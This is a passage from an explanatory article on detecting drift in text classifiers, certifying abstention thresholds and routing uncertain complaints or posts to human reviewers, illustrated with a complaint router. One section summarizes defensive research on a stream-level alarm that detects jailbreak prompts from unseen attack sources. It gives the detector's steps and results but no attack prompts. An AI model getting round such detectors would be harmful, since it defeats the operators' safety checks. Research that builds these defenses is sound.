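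| **Change in share of comments that are toxic but missed** | +0.012 | 0.005 | Yes | Yes |

The share of all comments that were toxic but missed rose from about 6.5% to 7.7%. That share would also rise if the 2017 sample contained more toxic comments, but the classifier labelled almost the same share of comments as toxic in both periods.

Xin and colleagues conclude that monitoring global drift alone is not enough. In their results, only monitors that use human annotations or true labels crossed their thresholds, so an operator without either would have received no alert.

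The global threshold also seems too high. The group tested a classifier on hate speech from another dataset, written partly to fool such models. The share of missed toxic texts rose by 13 percentage points, but global drift reached only 0.28, still too low to trigger an alarm. A threshold based on the usual variation between samples from the training period might have caught both shifts.

For a complaint router, the equivalent would be separate monitors for urgent groups, such as fraud complaints. These groups contain fewer texts, so their monitors need more time to collect enough evidence.

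### An alarm for unseen attacks

Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, built a stream-level alarm for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model produce a harmful response. Existing guardrails judge each prompt separately. The new detector tests whether a stream of attack prompts comes from a source outside the known ones. It works in four steps:

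1. For each known source, compute how far the new prompt's vector lies from that source, using Mahalanobis distance. The conformal p-value is roughly the share of held-out prompts from the source that lie at least as far away.
2. Average −log p over the latest ten prompts, separately for each source.
3. Keep the smallest average, which belongs to the source that best explains the recent prompts.
4. Raise an alarm if this average is at or above a threshold for three prompts in a row.

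If the prompts come from a known source, the average −log p for that source should be about 1. If only 2% of a source's held-out prompts lie as far away as the new ones, −log p is about 3.9. Because the detector keeps the smallest average across sources, a switch from one known source to another rarely triggers an alarm. A complaints operator could similarly treat each season as a known source, so that the usual rise in complaints after the holidays would not count as drift.

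Qian and colleagues held out each of 11 attack methods in turn and set the thresholds using only the others. In streams that switched to the held-out method, the ten-prompt detector raised an alarm after the switch in 45.8% of cases, compared with 64.8% for an alternative that accumulates evidence over the whole stream. Neither raised a false alarm in 1,835 streams from a single known source. The alternative is better at picking up weak but lasting evidence. The ten-prompt detector's decisions depend only on the latest 12 prompts, so prompts from the old source soon stop affecting them. Attack methods that resembled a known source were much harder to detect.

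After an alarm, the system escalates every later prompt in the stream. In an offline replay, adding the ten-prompt detector raised the share of otherwise successful attacks that the system intercepted from 39.7% to 47.1% with one existing guardrail and from 30.4% to 37.4% with another. In streams with a new source, every 100 additional escalations intercepted only about seven such attacks with the first guardrail and five with the second. These streams contained only attack prompts, so the yield would probably be lower if they also included prompts from ordinary users.

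### What an alarm permits

An alarm justifies precautions before anyone knows whether accuracy has fallen. The operator can tighten the threshold for abstaining, which sends more complaints to reviewers but helps only if the router's confidence is lower when it is wrong. If mistakes would be serious, the operator can stop automatic answers for all labels or only for those that changed most. In the chi-squared example, credit card complaints contributed 5 of the 10.4 points, so stopping automatic answers for that label would be a natural choice.

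The operator should also have clerks label a random sample of recent complaints to check whether the classifier is making more errors, because drift is often harmless. Rabanser and colleagues detected a shift between the standard training and test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, even though the split is supposed to be random. The sixes in the two sets looked slightly different, but the classifier performed well on both.

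The sample size limits what the operator can learn. Suppose the router's error rate used to be 8%, and clerks now find errors in 16% of the sampled complaints.

| Complaints labelled | Errors found | 95% interval for the new error rate |
|---|---|---|
| **50** | 8 | 8–29% |
| **100** | 16 | 10–24% |
| **400** | 64 | 13–20% |
| **1,000** | 160 | 14–18% |

With 50 labels, the error rate may have hardly changed or more than tripled. With 100, an increase is fairly certain but its size is unclear. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many labels. Even if clerks find no errors among 60 complaints, the true rate could be nearly 5%.

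Rabanser and colleagues propose a check that they report needs far fewer labels. They train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, then label the inputs that it most confidently identifies as new. If the original classifier does badly on these, the shift is probably harmful. However, the error rate in this targeted sample can be misleading for the period as a whole. If 5% of complaints concern a new topic and the router gets them all wrong, nearly every complaint in the sample could be an error, although the overall rate has risen by at most five points. A random sample is therefore still needed to measure the overall error rate, while the targeted sample is useful for finding the cause of the errors.

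Random checks should continue even when there is no alarm, because the label-free tests can miss some changes. None of them would have detected the company's decision to move medical debts to another department, for example. If clerks label a few random complaints every week, the operator can apply CUSUM to the errors they find.

### Why an alarm does not identify the errors

In the chi-squared example, the result depends only on the counts 25, 15 and 10, not on which complaints received each label. If customers now complain more about credit cards, all 50 labels could be correct. An alarm raises suspicion equally for every complaint in the window, so it cannot change how they rank. The operator still needs a score for each text to decide which ones to withhold.

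Measures that each indicate drift over a period can flag different texts within it. *Knowledge-driven Augmentation and Retrieval for Integrative Temporal Adaptation* (2026) measured changes in features, changes in terminology and the classifier's entropy on dated texts. All three measures tended to rise over the years in EU legal documents and computer science preprints. But in a set of hospital records, when the top 10% of texts by each measure were flagged, the overlap between the terminology and feature flags was only 0.37%. An operator who escalated the flagged texts would therefore send quite different ones to reviewers depending on the measure.

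Some tools are designed to explain what has changed. *DetAIL* (Madaan, Manjunatha and colleagues, 2022) gives each text a drift score, then hides one word at a time and records how the score changes. With insurance reviews as the reference, words such as "parents" and "sleep" contributed most to the score of a news sentence about a bad night's sleep. The tool also compares the grammatical patterns and kinds of names in the two sets of texts. Madaan and colleagues tested it on pairs of different datasets, which are easier to tell apart than successive years of complaints.

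Such explanations could help a clerk notice that "settlement" now often appears near "data breach". The clerk would still have to read some of those complaints to find out whether the router had sent them to the wrong department.

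## Setting the threshold for abstaining

An operator can use either the costs of errors and reviews or a target error rate to set the threshold for abstaining. Both methods rely on labelled complaints from the past, so drift can make the threshold wrong.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong label costs the company 10 and a clerk's review costs 1, in any common unit. If the router's confidence p is the true probability that its label is correct, answering costs 10 × (1 − p) on average. Answering is cheaper than a review when

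10 × (1 − p) < 1, so p > 0.9

A complaint with a confidence of 0.936 has an expected error cost of 0.64, so the router answers it. At a confidence of 0.74 the expected cost is 2.6, so a clerk should review it.

This is Chow's rule. Chow (1957) looked for the best system for recognising printed characters, and gave weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule for any number of labels: the classifier abstains when its largest probability is at most 1 − c, where c is the cost of abstaining divided by the cost of an error (here, 0.1).

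Some errors may cost more than others. Suppose that sending a fraud complaint to the credit card team costs 50. If the router gives a complaint a 95% chance of being about a credit card and a 5% chance of being about fraud, answering "credit card" costs 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 on average. A clerk should review the complaint, even though the router's confidence is above 0.9.

The rule is optimal only if the probabilities are exactly right, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls impossible in practice. After drift, a confidence of 0.92 might mean an accuracy of only 80%. If the confidence were right, answering 100 such complaints would produce 8 errors, at a cost of 80. Reviewing them would cost 100, so the router answers them all. But at 80% accuracy it makes 20 errors, at a cost of 200, which is twice the cost of reviewing.

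The operator can fit a new temperature on recent labels or simply raise the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold a probability is on. If the threshold is 0.8, true probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. The operator therefore only has to find the confidence above which recent labels are right at least 90% of the time. If clerks check 50 recent complaints with a confidence near 0.92 and find 40 correct labels, the 95% interval for accuracy is 67–89%, which is just enough evidence to stop answering such complaints.

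Drift may also affect some labels more than others. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. If complaints about pandemic relief cards make the label "credit card" unreliable, the operator can raise the threshold for that label alone.

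### A target error rate instead of costs

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) notes that costs can be hard to state when errors and rejections have different physical units, as when a mistake harms a customer and a review takes up a clerk's time. It describes an alternative, the bounded-improvement model, in which the operator sets a maximum selective risk and the classifier answers as many texts as possible within that limit.

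A 10% limit on selective risk is looser than Chow's threshold of 0.9. Suppose the router is right about 99% of 800 complaints and 60% of another 200. Answering all 1,000 gives 8 + 80 = 88 errors, so the selective risk is 8.8%, within the limit. But if an error costs 10 and a review costs 1, the 80 errors on the difficult complaints cost 800, while reviewing all 200 would have cost only 200. Because the limit applies to the average, a low error rate on easy complaints can offset a high one on difficult complaints. An operator who knows the costs of errors and reviews should therefore use them to set the threshold.

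Choosing the lowest threshold whose error rate on the calibration data is at most the 10% target tends to select one that met the target by luck. If the router answers ten calibration complaints without an error, its true error rate could still easily be 20%, and the more thresholds the operator tries, the more likely one of them is to look good by chance.

### Certifying a threshold

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. For each candidate, the hypothesis is that its risk exceeds the target, and the operator may use the candidate only if the calibration data reject that hypothesis. Saeed and colleagues apply the method to text as follows:

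1. Split the calibration data into two halves.
2. Use one half to choose a few candidate thresholds, and order them from strictest to most permissive.
3. On the other half, apply the strictest candidate and count the answers n and the errors e. Compute an upper bound on the selective risk from these counts.
4. If the bound is below the target, test the next candidate. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed. If none passed, abstain on everything.

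The upper bound is the Clopper-Pearson bound. It is the error rate r at which e or fewer errors in n answers would have a probability of exactly δ, where 1 − δ is the required certainty. When there are no errors, this simplifies to

(1 − r)ⁿ = δ

At 90% certainty δ is 0.1. Since 0.9²¹ is 0.109 and 0.9²² is 0.098, certifying a risk of 10% takes 22 answers without an error. Every error raises the number of answers needed:

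| Errors observed | Answers needed to certify 10% | Answers needed to certify 5% |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 22 | 45 |
| **1** | 38 | 77 |
| **2** | 52 | 105 |
| **5** | 91 | 184 |

Suppose the second half of the router's calibration data has 400 complaints and the target is 10%.

| Confidence threshold | Answers | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.98** | 100 | 3 | 3.0% | 6.6% | Pass |
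| **0.95** | 180 | 8 | 4.4% | 7.1% | Pass |
| **0.90** | 260 | 19 | 7.3% | 9.8% | Pass |
| **0.85** | 320 | 28 | 8.8% | 11.1% | Fail |

The operator sets the threshold at 0.90, which gives 65% coverage. A threshold of 0.85 has an observed error rate under 10%, but it fails because 320 answers are too few to rule out a true rate above the target.

Testing several candidates normally requires a correction. With 20 candidates, the Bonferroni correction would test each at δ/20, and certifying an error rate of at most 10% would then take 51 error-free answers instead of 22. The fixed order makes the correction unnecessary, because the procedure can end up with a bad threshold only if it wrongly passes the first bad one it reaches, and the probability of that is at most δ.

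Testing the strictest thresholds first can make the procedure stop too early. At a very strict threshold, the classifier might answer only 15 calibration complaints. Even with no errors, the upper bound on its error rate is 14%, so the threshold fails and the procedure never reaches more permissive ones that might have passed. In their test on photographs, Angelopoulos and colleagues left out thresholds at which the model gave fewer than 25 answers. They also describe a variant that starts from several points in the order and divides δ among them. With four starting points, the threshold at each one needs at least 36 answers to pass, even if all are correct.

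The confidence scores don't have to be calibrated, because the guarantee comes from the tests on independent data. *When to Forget* (2026) makes this point explicitly and uses the same kind of test to decide when an AI agent should drop material from its context. A badly calibrated score is still safe to use on data like the calibration data, but if the score ranks errors badly, the router will give few answers.

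### What the guarantee assumes

The 90% means that if many operators each drew a new calibration sample and ran the procedure, at most about one in ten would get a threshold whose true risk exceeds the target. The target applies to all answered complaints together, so the error rate for fraud complaints alone could be much higher.

The guarantee also requires the calibration and future complaints to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one unchanging distribution meet this condition, but complaints from a new period generally do not. In the earlier example of reporting by period, the router made 24 errors in 800 answers on the training period, few enough to certify a risk of at most 5% with 90% certainty. At the same threshold, its selective risk in the later period was 7.5%. A larger calibration sample from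 the old period would not have helped, because it would only have given a more precise estimate of the old risk.

The most direct remedy is to repeat the test on labels from the new period. At 65% coverage, the router answers about 91 of a random sample of 140 recent complaints, which is enough to certify an error rate of at most 10% if no more than five answers are wrong. To check only the current threshold, clerks can label just the answered complaints, but choosing a threshold that lets the router answer more also requires labels for complaints it abstained on. The incoming complaints may change again before the labels are ready.

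The threshold will need to change over time, so it should be kept separate from the model. Some developers instead train a language model to decline questions it would get wrong, which fixes its coverage. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, compared the two approaches on factual questions. Coverage under one of the training methods, TruthRL, barely changed even when they retrained the model with different rewards for abstaining. When they trained the model only for accuracy and then applied a threshold to a separate confidence score, selective risk was on average 1.5 percentage points lower than with TruthRL at the same coverage. The operator could also still adjust the threshold.

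### Prediction sets and weights

Conformal prediction methods return a set of labels instead of a single one. In the simplest version, the operator computes 1 − p for each calibration text, where p is the probability that the classifier assigned to the correct label. With 99 texts and a target of 10%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest of these values. If the cut-off is 0.7, the set for a new complaint contains every label with a probability of at least 0.3. Probabilities of 0.94, 0.05 and 0.01 give a set with one label, so the router answers. Probabilities of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 give a set with two labels, so the router abstains.

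If the data are exchangeable, the set contains the correct label at least 90% of the time. This does not guarantee a selective risk of 10% or less. Suppose 600 of 1,000 complaints get one label, which is wrong for 90 of them, and the other 400 get two labels, both wrong for 10 of them. The sets omit the correct label for 100 complaints, the permitted 10%, but the selective risk is 90/600, or 15%, if the classifier abstains whenever a set has two labels.

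Weighted methods try to correct for drift by giving more weight to calibration texts that resemble the new ones. Under covariate shift, the right weight is

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

The operator can estimate each text's weight with a classifier trained to tell old texts from new ones. If the training set has equal numbers of each, the classifier's odds that a text is new estimate its weight. Suppose the router is wrong about 20% of the slangy complaints it answers and 5% of the others, and that slang rises from 5% of answered complaints to 40%. Each slangy calibration complaint gets a weight of 0.40/0.05 = 8, and each of the others gets 0.60/0.95 = 0.63. Weighting raises the estimated error rate from 5.75% to 11%, so the operator can tell, without any new labels, that the threshold is too loose.

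Weighting reduces the effective sample size to about (Σw)²/Σw², which is only 280 for the 1,000 answered complaints in this example. Errors also no longer count equally, so the operator needs a different bound from Clopper-Pearson. Weighting cannot help with a new topic, such as pandemic relief cards, because the calibration data contains no similar complaints. It also cannot account for the company's decision to move its medical debts to another department, because every weight would remain 1 and the estimated risk would not change.

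Under label shift, the weight depends on the label instead. If credit reporting grows from 20% of complaints to 80%, its calibration examples get a weight of 4 and all others get 0.25. Podkopaev and Ramdas developed conformal methods for this case in 2021. The new shares can be estimated from the counts of predicted labels, so this approach also needs no new labels. It fails if the wording within a category has changed.

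Barber, Candès and colleagues proposed a version of conformal prediction in 2023 that doesn't require a model of the shift. The operator fixes the weights in advance, for example by reducing them by 10% for every week of age. The guarantee loosens depending on how much the weighted examples differ from the new one. The method needs a steady supply of recent labels. If labels arrive three months late, even the most heavily weighted examples are three months old.

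### Updating the threshold as labels arrive

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, changes the permitted miss rate after every text:

new α = current α + γ × (target − miss)

where miss is 1 if the set left out the correct label and 0 if it did not. With a target of 0.10 and a step γ of 0.01, a miss lowers α by 0.009 and a success raises it by 0.001. A run of misses therefore makes the sets larger, and a router that answers only when the set has one label abstains more often.

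The long-run miss rate approaches the target for any sequence of texts, however the data drift, but the guarantee tightens slowly. If α starts at 0.10, it keeps the average miss rate within 9.1 points of the target after 1,000 texts and within 0.9 points after 10,000. The average can also meet the target because a month of excessive caution offsets a month with too many misses. The guarantee covers how often the prediction sets omit the true label, not the error rate among the texts the classifier answers.

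The method needs the correct label for every text, including the complaints that the router answered and no clerk reviewed. Late labels also delay the method's response to a change. If 200 complaints arrive each day and labels take 30 days, the router handles 6,000 complaints after a change before the first label reflects it.

Lee, Jung and Park (2025), in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*, require less. Their system learns only whether each answer it gave was right, as from a thumbs up or down. For a router, a department that sends back a misdirected complaint would provide the same information. In each round, the system draws a threshold at random from a grid, answers if the confidence score is at or above it, and then makes thresholds that would have led to a high loss less likely. For a target risk α, the losses are:

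- 0 for a correct answer
- λ / (1 + λ) for a wrong answer
- (1 + λα) / (1 + λ) for abstaining

λ controls how strongly errors count. Lee and colleagues set it to √T for a run of T texts. With 10,000 texts and a target of 10%, λ is 100, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.99, and the penalty for abstaining is 0.11. The ratio is about 9 to 1, close to the 10 to 1 in the example of Chow's rule.

One piece of feedback provides information about many thresholds. Suppose a complaint has a score of 0.93. If the system answers it and is wrong, every threshold up to 0.93 would have led to the same wrong answer. If the system abstains, every threshold above 0.93 would also have led it to abstain, at a known loss. Using this information lowers the bound on the system's regret, which is its total loss minus that of the best single threshold in hindsight. The bound shrinks by a factor of √H, where H is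 the number of thresholds in the grid, so with 100 thresholds it is ten times smaller.

The regret bound also limits the errors. One threshold in the grid is so strict that it always abstains, and a system with low regret cannot do much worse than that threshold. It follows that, for any sequence of texts,

errors − α × answers ≤ [answers + (1 + λ) × regret] / λ

Both sides grow at most in proportion to √T, so the excess over the target becomes negligible if the system keeps answering a fixed share of texts. For 10,000 texts and 100 thresholds, the regret bound is a multiple of √(10,000 × ln 100) ≈ 215, so the guarantee could allow a few hundred more errors than the target over the run. Lee and colleagues tested the method on question answering and dialogue, including under distribution shift, and report that it controlled selective risk without abstaining too often. A router would also need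 reliable feedback. If departments handle misdirected complaints without reporting them, the system counts those errors as correct answers and lowers its threshold.

Some work uses only unlabelled data from the new environment. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) obtains guarantees for systems that imitate an expert by having them stop where rules that all fit the training data disagree. The base version assumes that the expert follows the same rule in the training environment and the new one.

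### Certified thresholds under ten shifts

In an October 2026 preprint, Saeed and colleagues tested how well certified thresholds hold up when the data change. They used three language models, Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, which choose from a numbered list of options. They fine-tuned the Qwen models on four tasks (news topics, film-review sentiment, yes/no questions about a passage, and science questions), with three random seeds each. Calibration data came from these tasks and from two datasets used as proxies for shift, SciQ (science questions) and Emotion (short texts labelled by emotion).

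The test data had ten shifts:

- **New domains:** bank customers' requests with 77 possible intents (Banking77), financial tweets with 20 topics, and the exam questions of MMLU.
- **Label shift:** news stories with the most common topic 10 or 100 times as frequent as the rarest.
- **New classes:** requests to an assistant, half of them matching none of its 15 listed intents, with "none of the above" as an option (CLINC150).
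- **Changed options:** the original tasks with the options in another order, reworded, joined by a near-duplicate, or without the correct option.

Nine shifts and three seeds gave 27 tests per model, excluding the last case, where every answer is wrong. A violation is a test in which the error rate among the answers exceeded the target.

The group compared maximum probability with a learned uncertainty score. The learned score is a logistic regression that predicts errors from the maximum probability, entropy, margin and number of options. A fuller version, the SHIFT-JEV score, also uses the total probability the model gives to valid option numbers and, for the smaller model, whether the answer stays the same when the options are reordered. "Pooled" thresholds are set using the original tasks and proxy shifts together. Coverage is averaged over the nine shifts, and the target risk is 10%.

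| Score and threshold | Violations, 0.6B | Coverage, 0.6B | Violations, 4B | Coverage, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Maximum probability, pooled** | 15 of 27 | 43.4% | 5 of 27 | 55.5% |
| **Conformal sets with one label** | 14 | 53.6% | 9 | 73.8% |
| **Uncertainty score, pooled** | 5 | 37.9% | 3 | 55.8% |
| **SHIFT-JEV score, original tasks only** | 4 | 33.3% | 6 | 60.4% |
| **SHIFT-JEV score, with routing by drift** | 4 | 33.3% | 6 | 60.1% |
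| **SHIFT-JEV score, stricter of two thresholds** | 3 | 32.8% | 2 | 52.7% |

The learned scores had fewer violations than maximum probability on the smaller model, although all the scores ranked errors about equally well within each shift. Saeed and colleagues suggest that a single cut-off on maximum probability does not work across tasks with very different numbers of options. A router with a fixed list of labels would probably gain less from the learned scores.

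The advantage also depends on the model. For Phi-4-mini, which Saeed and colleagues did not fine-tune, maximum probability had no violations in nine tests, while each of the two learned scores had two. They consider maximum probability a reasonable choice for a model without fine-tuning.

A system can have few violations simply because it rarely answers. At a 5% target, the full SHIFT-JEV system had no violations, but it answered none of the shifted inputs on the smaller model and 1.4% on the larger. Certification used half of the calibration data, or 400 examples. Certifying a 5% error rate on the answered examples required an observed rate below about 2–3%, which the candidates rarely achieved. No threshold would have helped with Banking77 or the financial tweets on the smaller model, where even the most confident 5% of labels were wrong 30–60% of the time.

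The case without the correct option shows what can happen when a new class has no label. At the 10% target, the full system abstained on only about 40% of these inputs with either model and answered the rest incorrectly. With the larger model, the abstention rate ranged from 14% to 72% across seeds.

### What distance from the training data added

Saeed and colleagues also measured how far each input's vector was from the vectors of the original tasks. A risk model using only these distances performed near chance at ranking errors, with an error AUROC of 0.54 on the smaller model and 0.50 on the larger. The scores based on confidence had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.81.

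Adding distance to the SHIFT-JEV score made it worse. Summed over targets of 5%, 10% and 20%, violations rose from 16 to 20 on the smaller model and from 9 to 19 on the larger. At the 10% target alone, they stayed at 4 on the smaller model and rose from 6 to 9 on the larger. The score had learned from the two proxy shifts that the models tend to get unfamiliar inputs wrong. This was true of intent lists with many options, but not of the new-class data, which were unfamiliar and fairly easy. The exam questions resembled the original tasks, but the models got many of them wrong with high confidence.

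A later experiment used distance to choose a threshold rather than to rank inputs. Inputs far from the original tasks got the stricter of two thresholds, one certified on those tasks and the other on the proxy shifts. This changed little because the proxy threshold was seldom stricter. At the 10% target, the violation counts did not change.

Applying the stricter threshold to every input gave the fewest violations for both scores but lowered coverage. On the larger model at the 10% target, coverage fell from 60.1% with routing to 52.7%. On the smaller model at the 20% target, it fell by 10.4 points. Saeed and colleagues noticed this rule only after seeing the results, so it needs a test on new data. The difference between 3 and 4 violations in 27 tests that share the same items also means little by itself.

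Switching to the stricter threshold after a drift alarm had mixed results. On the exam questions, the share of simulated streams that exceeded a 10% risk fell from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger. On CLINC150, the share rose from 20% to 38% for the smaller model, and coverage fell from 14% to 5% without making the remaining answers safer.

New labels helped more in some cases. After retraining the models on three of the shifts, Saeed and colleagues certified a new threshold for each using 160 labelled examples. On CLINC150, the models would have answered nothing with the old threshold. With the new ones, the smaller model answered 44.5% of inputs with a 4.5% error rate, and the larger answered 67.0% with a 3.5% error rate. But on the financial tweets, the models answered few inputs with the new thresholds and got 40% and 27% of those wrong.

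### Testing the procedure on past periods

Saeed and colleagues switched tasks, altered label frequencies or edited the options, but did not test changes over time or models with more than about 4 billion parameters. Complaints from successive years differ less from each other than bank requests differ from exam questions, so a certified threshold may hold up better on them, but we cannot tell from this experiment by how much.

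An operator with several years of labelled complaints can test whether a threshold certified on one year's data still meets its risk target the next year. For a router trained on complaints up to 2017, the operator certifies a threshold on 2018 and records the selective risk on 2019, then certifies one on 2019 and tests it on 2020, and so on, without changing the router. Suppose the target is 10% and the risks in the following years are 9%, 13% and 11%. Lowering the target to 7% would leave a margin for drift, and the operator can repeat the test at 7% to see how much coverage falls.

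The operator could use the same data to test the rule of using the stricter threshold. This means certifying one threshold on each of the last two years, applying the stricter one, and comparing its violations and coverage with those of the latest threshold alone. Three or four pairs of years is a small sample, and a threshold that had no violations in any of them could still fail in a year like 2020, when a new subject appeared within weeks.

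## Passing abstained inputs to a person or another model

When the router abstains, the text goes to a person or another model. The error rate of the whole service therefore depends partly on how well that person or model handles these difficult texts.

### Four destinations

A clerk can help with almost any complaint the classifier abstains on, because they can look up the customer's account, ask a colleague or read the memo that moved medical debts to another department. But clerks are slow and expensive, and people often disagree about borderline texts. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), three trained native speakers labeled each of 540,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was only 0.50, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

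A stronger or newer model usually costs less than a clerk, and it helps if its training data covers something the router's does not, such as the data breach behind the "settlement" complaint. Older models may add little. The fallback in the StockTwits study, for example, recovered less than a third of the lost F1.

A third option is to search a collection of documents for current information and add the relevant ones to a model's prompt. This helps when the missing fact is written down, as with the memo about medical debts, and somebody keeps the collection up to date. It does not help with a complaint that is too vague for anyone to sort.

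The last option is a safe default, an action that does little harm whatever the correct label is. A company can put the complaint in a general inbox, and a social network can limit how many people see a post until someone checks it. A default makes sense when a delay does much less harm than a wrong label. It doesn't help identify the correct label, so someone still has to read the complaint.

### Testing a second model on the abstained texts

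A second model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much it will help, because it will receive only texts that were difficult for the router. In an earlier example, the router abstained on 200 of 1,000 complaints. It would have mislabelled 80 of those, and it made 40 errors on the 800 it labelled. Suppose the company can choose between two other models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
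| **Accuracy on all 1,000 complaints** | 92% | 85% |
| **Errors on the 800 that the router answers** | 10 | 110 |
| **Errors on the 200 abstained complaints** | 70 | 40 |
| **Total errors if it labels only the 200** | 110 | 80 |
| **Total errors if it labels all 1,000** | 80 | 150 |

Model A is much more accurate than the router, but it tends to get the same complaints wrong, so escalating to it removes only 10 of the 120 errors. Escalating to Model B removes 40, even though Model B is less accurate than the router. Model A would be more useful as a replacement for the router, if the company can afford to run it on five times as many complaints.

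To get these numbers, the operator has clerks label a random sample of abstained complaints and runs both models on them. The gain is the number of complaints that only the second model gets right, minus the number that only the router gets right. If Model A corrects 30 of the router's labels but replaces 20 correct ones with wrong ones, the difference could easily be due to chance, so the operator would need more than 200 labels to be sure that Model A helps. The operator can also use abstained complaints to set a confidence threshold for the second model, and send complaints that score below it to a clerk.

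A large model may not be good enough to replace the clerk. Tonneau and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1 on their set of tweets without training it for the task. It could catch most of the hateful tweets only at very low precision, meaning that few of the tweets it labelled hateful really were. They tested it on representative tweets rather than ones a classifier had abstained on, and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

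### When the queue more than doubles

Suppose the company receives 10,000 messages a day and the router abstains on 10% of them, so clerks review 1,000. Then the messages change, the router's confidence falls, and at the same threshold it abstains on 25%, which sends the clerks 2,500 messages a day. If they can only review 1,000, the backlog grows by 1,500 a day and reaches 7,500 after five days.

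Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) measured a jump of this size in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, though it came from a change of language rather than the passage of time. They fine-tuned a multilingual version of BERT to detect hate speech in English posts. Their system allows a post if its hate score is below 0.031, flags it if the score is above 0.80, and sends the rest to a reviewer. They chose these thresholds on English posts, then ran the system on 3,017 other English posts and on versions of those same posts that mixed Tamil and English.

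The share of posts sent to review rose from 13.8% to 29.7%. The share of hateful posts the system allowed fell from 4.0% to 1.1%, but the share of harmless posts it wrongly flagged rose from 6.9% to 10.4%. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues then tried sending a post to review whenever the system treated its two versions differently. This reduced automatic errors, but only by sending even more posts to review.

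An operator with too many messages to review can raise coverage, rank the queue by expected harm, or add reviewers. To raise coverage, the operator lowers the confidence threshold until the router again abstains on only 1,000 messages. To rank by expected harm, the operator multiplies each message's chance of a wrong label by the harm that error would cause. Clerks then start at the top of the list, and the messages they do not reach get the router's label.

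Suppose 500 of the 2,500 messages may be about fraud. Each of these has a 20% chance of getting a wrong label, and a wrong label costs 50. The other 2,000 each have a 30% chance of getting a wrong label, which costs 10. A review costs 1, and for simplicity the clerks make no mistakes.

| Response | Reviews | Wrong labels | Cost of wrong labels | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Raise coverage** | 1,000 | 400 | 8,000 | 9,000 |
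| **Rank by expected harm** | 1,000 | 450 | 4,500 | 5,500 |
| **Add reviewers** | 2,500 | 0 | 0 | 2,500 |

If the operator lowers the threshold, the clerks see only ordinary complaints, because the router is less confident about those than about possible fraud complaints. Ranking by expected harm puts the possible fraud complaints first, since each has an expected harm of 10 rather than 3. This ranking leaves 50 more wrong labels but results in much less harm.

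Adding reviewers is cheapest here because, as in Chow's rule, each review costs less than the error it is expected to prevent. But it also takes longest, since the company has to recruit and train people, so ranking the queue is better in the first weeks. The company should estimate the chances of a wrong label from recent reviews rather than from the router's confidence, which the change that filled the queue may have made unreliable.

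### How much reviewers can handle

Tonneau and colleagues give a simple formula for review capacity:

texts finished per day = reviewers × texts per hour × hours per day / reviewers per text

They assume that a moderator reviews 100 tweets an hour for eight hours and that three moderators check every tweet, which comes to about 267 finished tweets per moderator per day. At that rate, the company would need 4 clerks for 1,000 messages a day and 10 for 2,500. If one clerk checked each message instead of three, it would need 2 clerks for 1,000 messages and 4 for 2,500. Complaints are longer than tweets, so the real numbers would be higher.

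The tweets came from a complete record of one day on Twitter in September 2022. On average across eight languages, only 0.29% were hateful, and no detector could find most of these without also flagging many harmless tweets. The detectors were much better at ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores. Tonneau and colleagues therefore simulated moderators who work down a list ranked by

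predicted hate × log(1 + interactions in the first ten minutes)

This is a version of ranking by expected harm that uses interactions, such as likes and replies, as a proxy for how many people see a tweet. The simulation used the moderator numbers the company reported in 2023, scaled down to the share of moderation work that concerned hate speech. That workforce would have prevented an average of 24.5% of interactions with hateful tweets across the six languages with staffing figures, but almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

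The next table shows how many moderators it would take to do better in all eight languages. Costs are given as shares of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion.

| Reviewers per tweet | Tweets per hour | To prevent 80% of interactions with hate | To review 80% of hateful tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 100 | 21,665 moderators (7.9%) | 26,654 moderators (16.6%) |
| **1** | 100 | 7,222 moderators (2.6%) | 8,885 moderators (5.5%) |
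| **1** | 200 | 3,611 moderators (1.3%) | 4,442 moderators (2.8%) |

Preventing most interactions with hateful tweets costs about half as much as finding most of the tweets. Two-thirds of the hateful tweets had no interactions after ten minutes, while the 11% with the most interactions accounted for 80% of all interactions. Using one reviewer per tweet instead of three cuts the cost by two-thirds but leaves no check on that reviewer's mistakes, which matters when annotators agree only moderately.

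Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate speech persists because of how platforms spend their money rather than technical limits. For English tweets alone, preventing 80% of interactions with hate speech would cost about 1.3% of revenue, compared with a maximum fine of 10% under British law. But their simulation assumes that moderators recognise every hateful tweet they review and act on it in time. It also covers only one day, so it does not show what happens when the language of abuse changes. A detector trained on older tweets might give tweets containing a new term of abuse low scores, so they might never reach a moderator.

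### Learning to defer

A confidence threshold takes no account of how good the reviewer is. A clerk may be excellent at recognising fraud but no better than the router at telling debt collection from credit reporting. Learning to defer is a way of training a classifier so that it passes on a text only when the person is more likely to be right. Leaving aside the cost of a review, the best rule is to defer if

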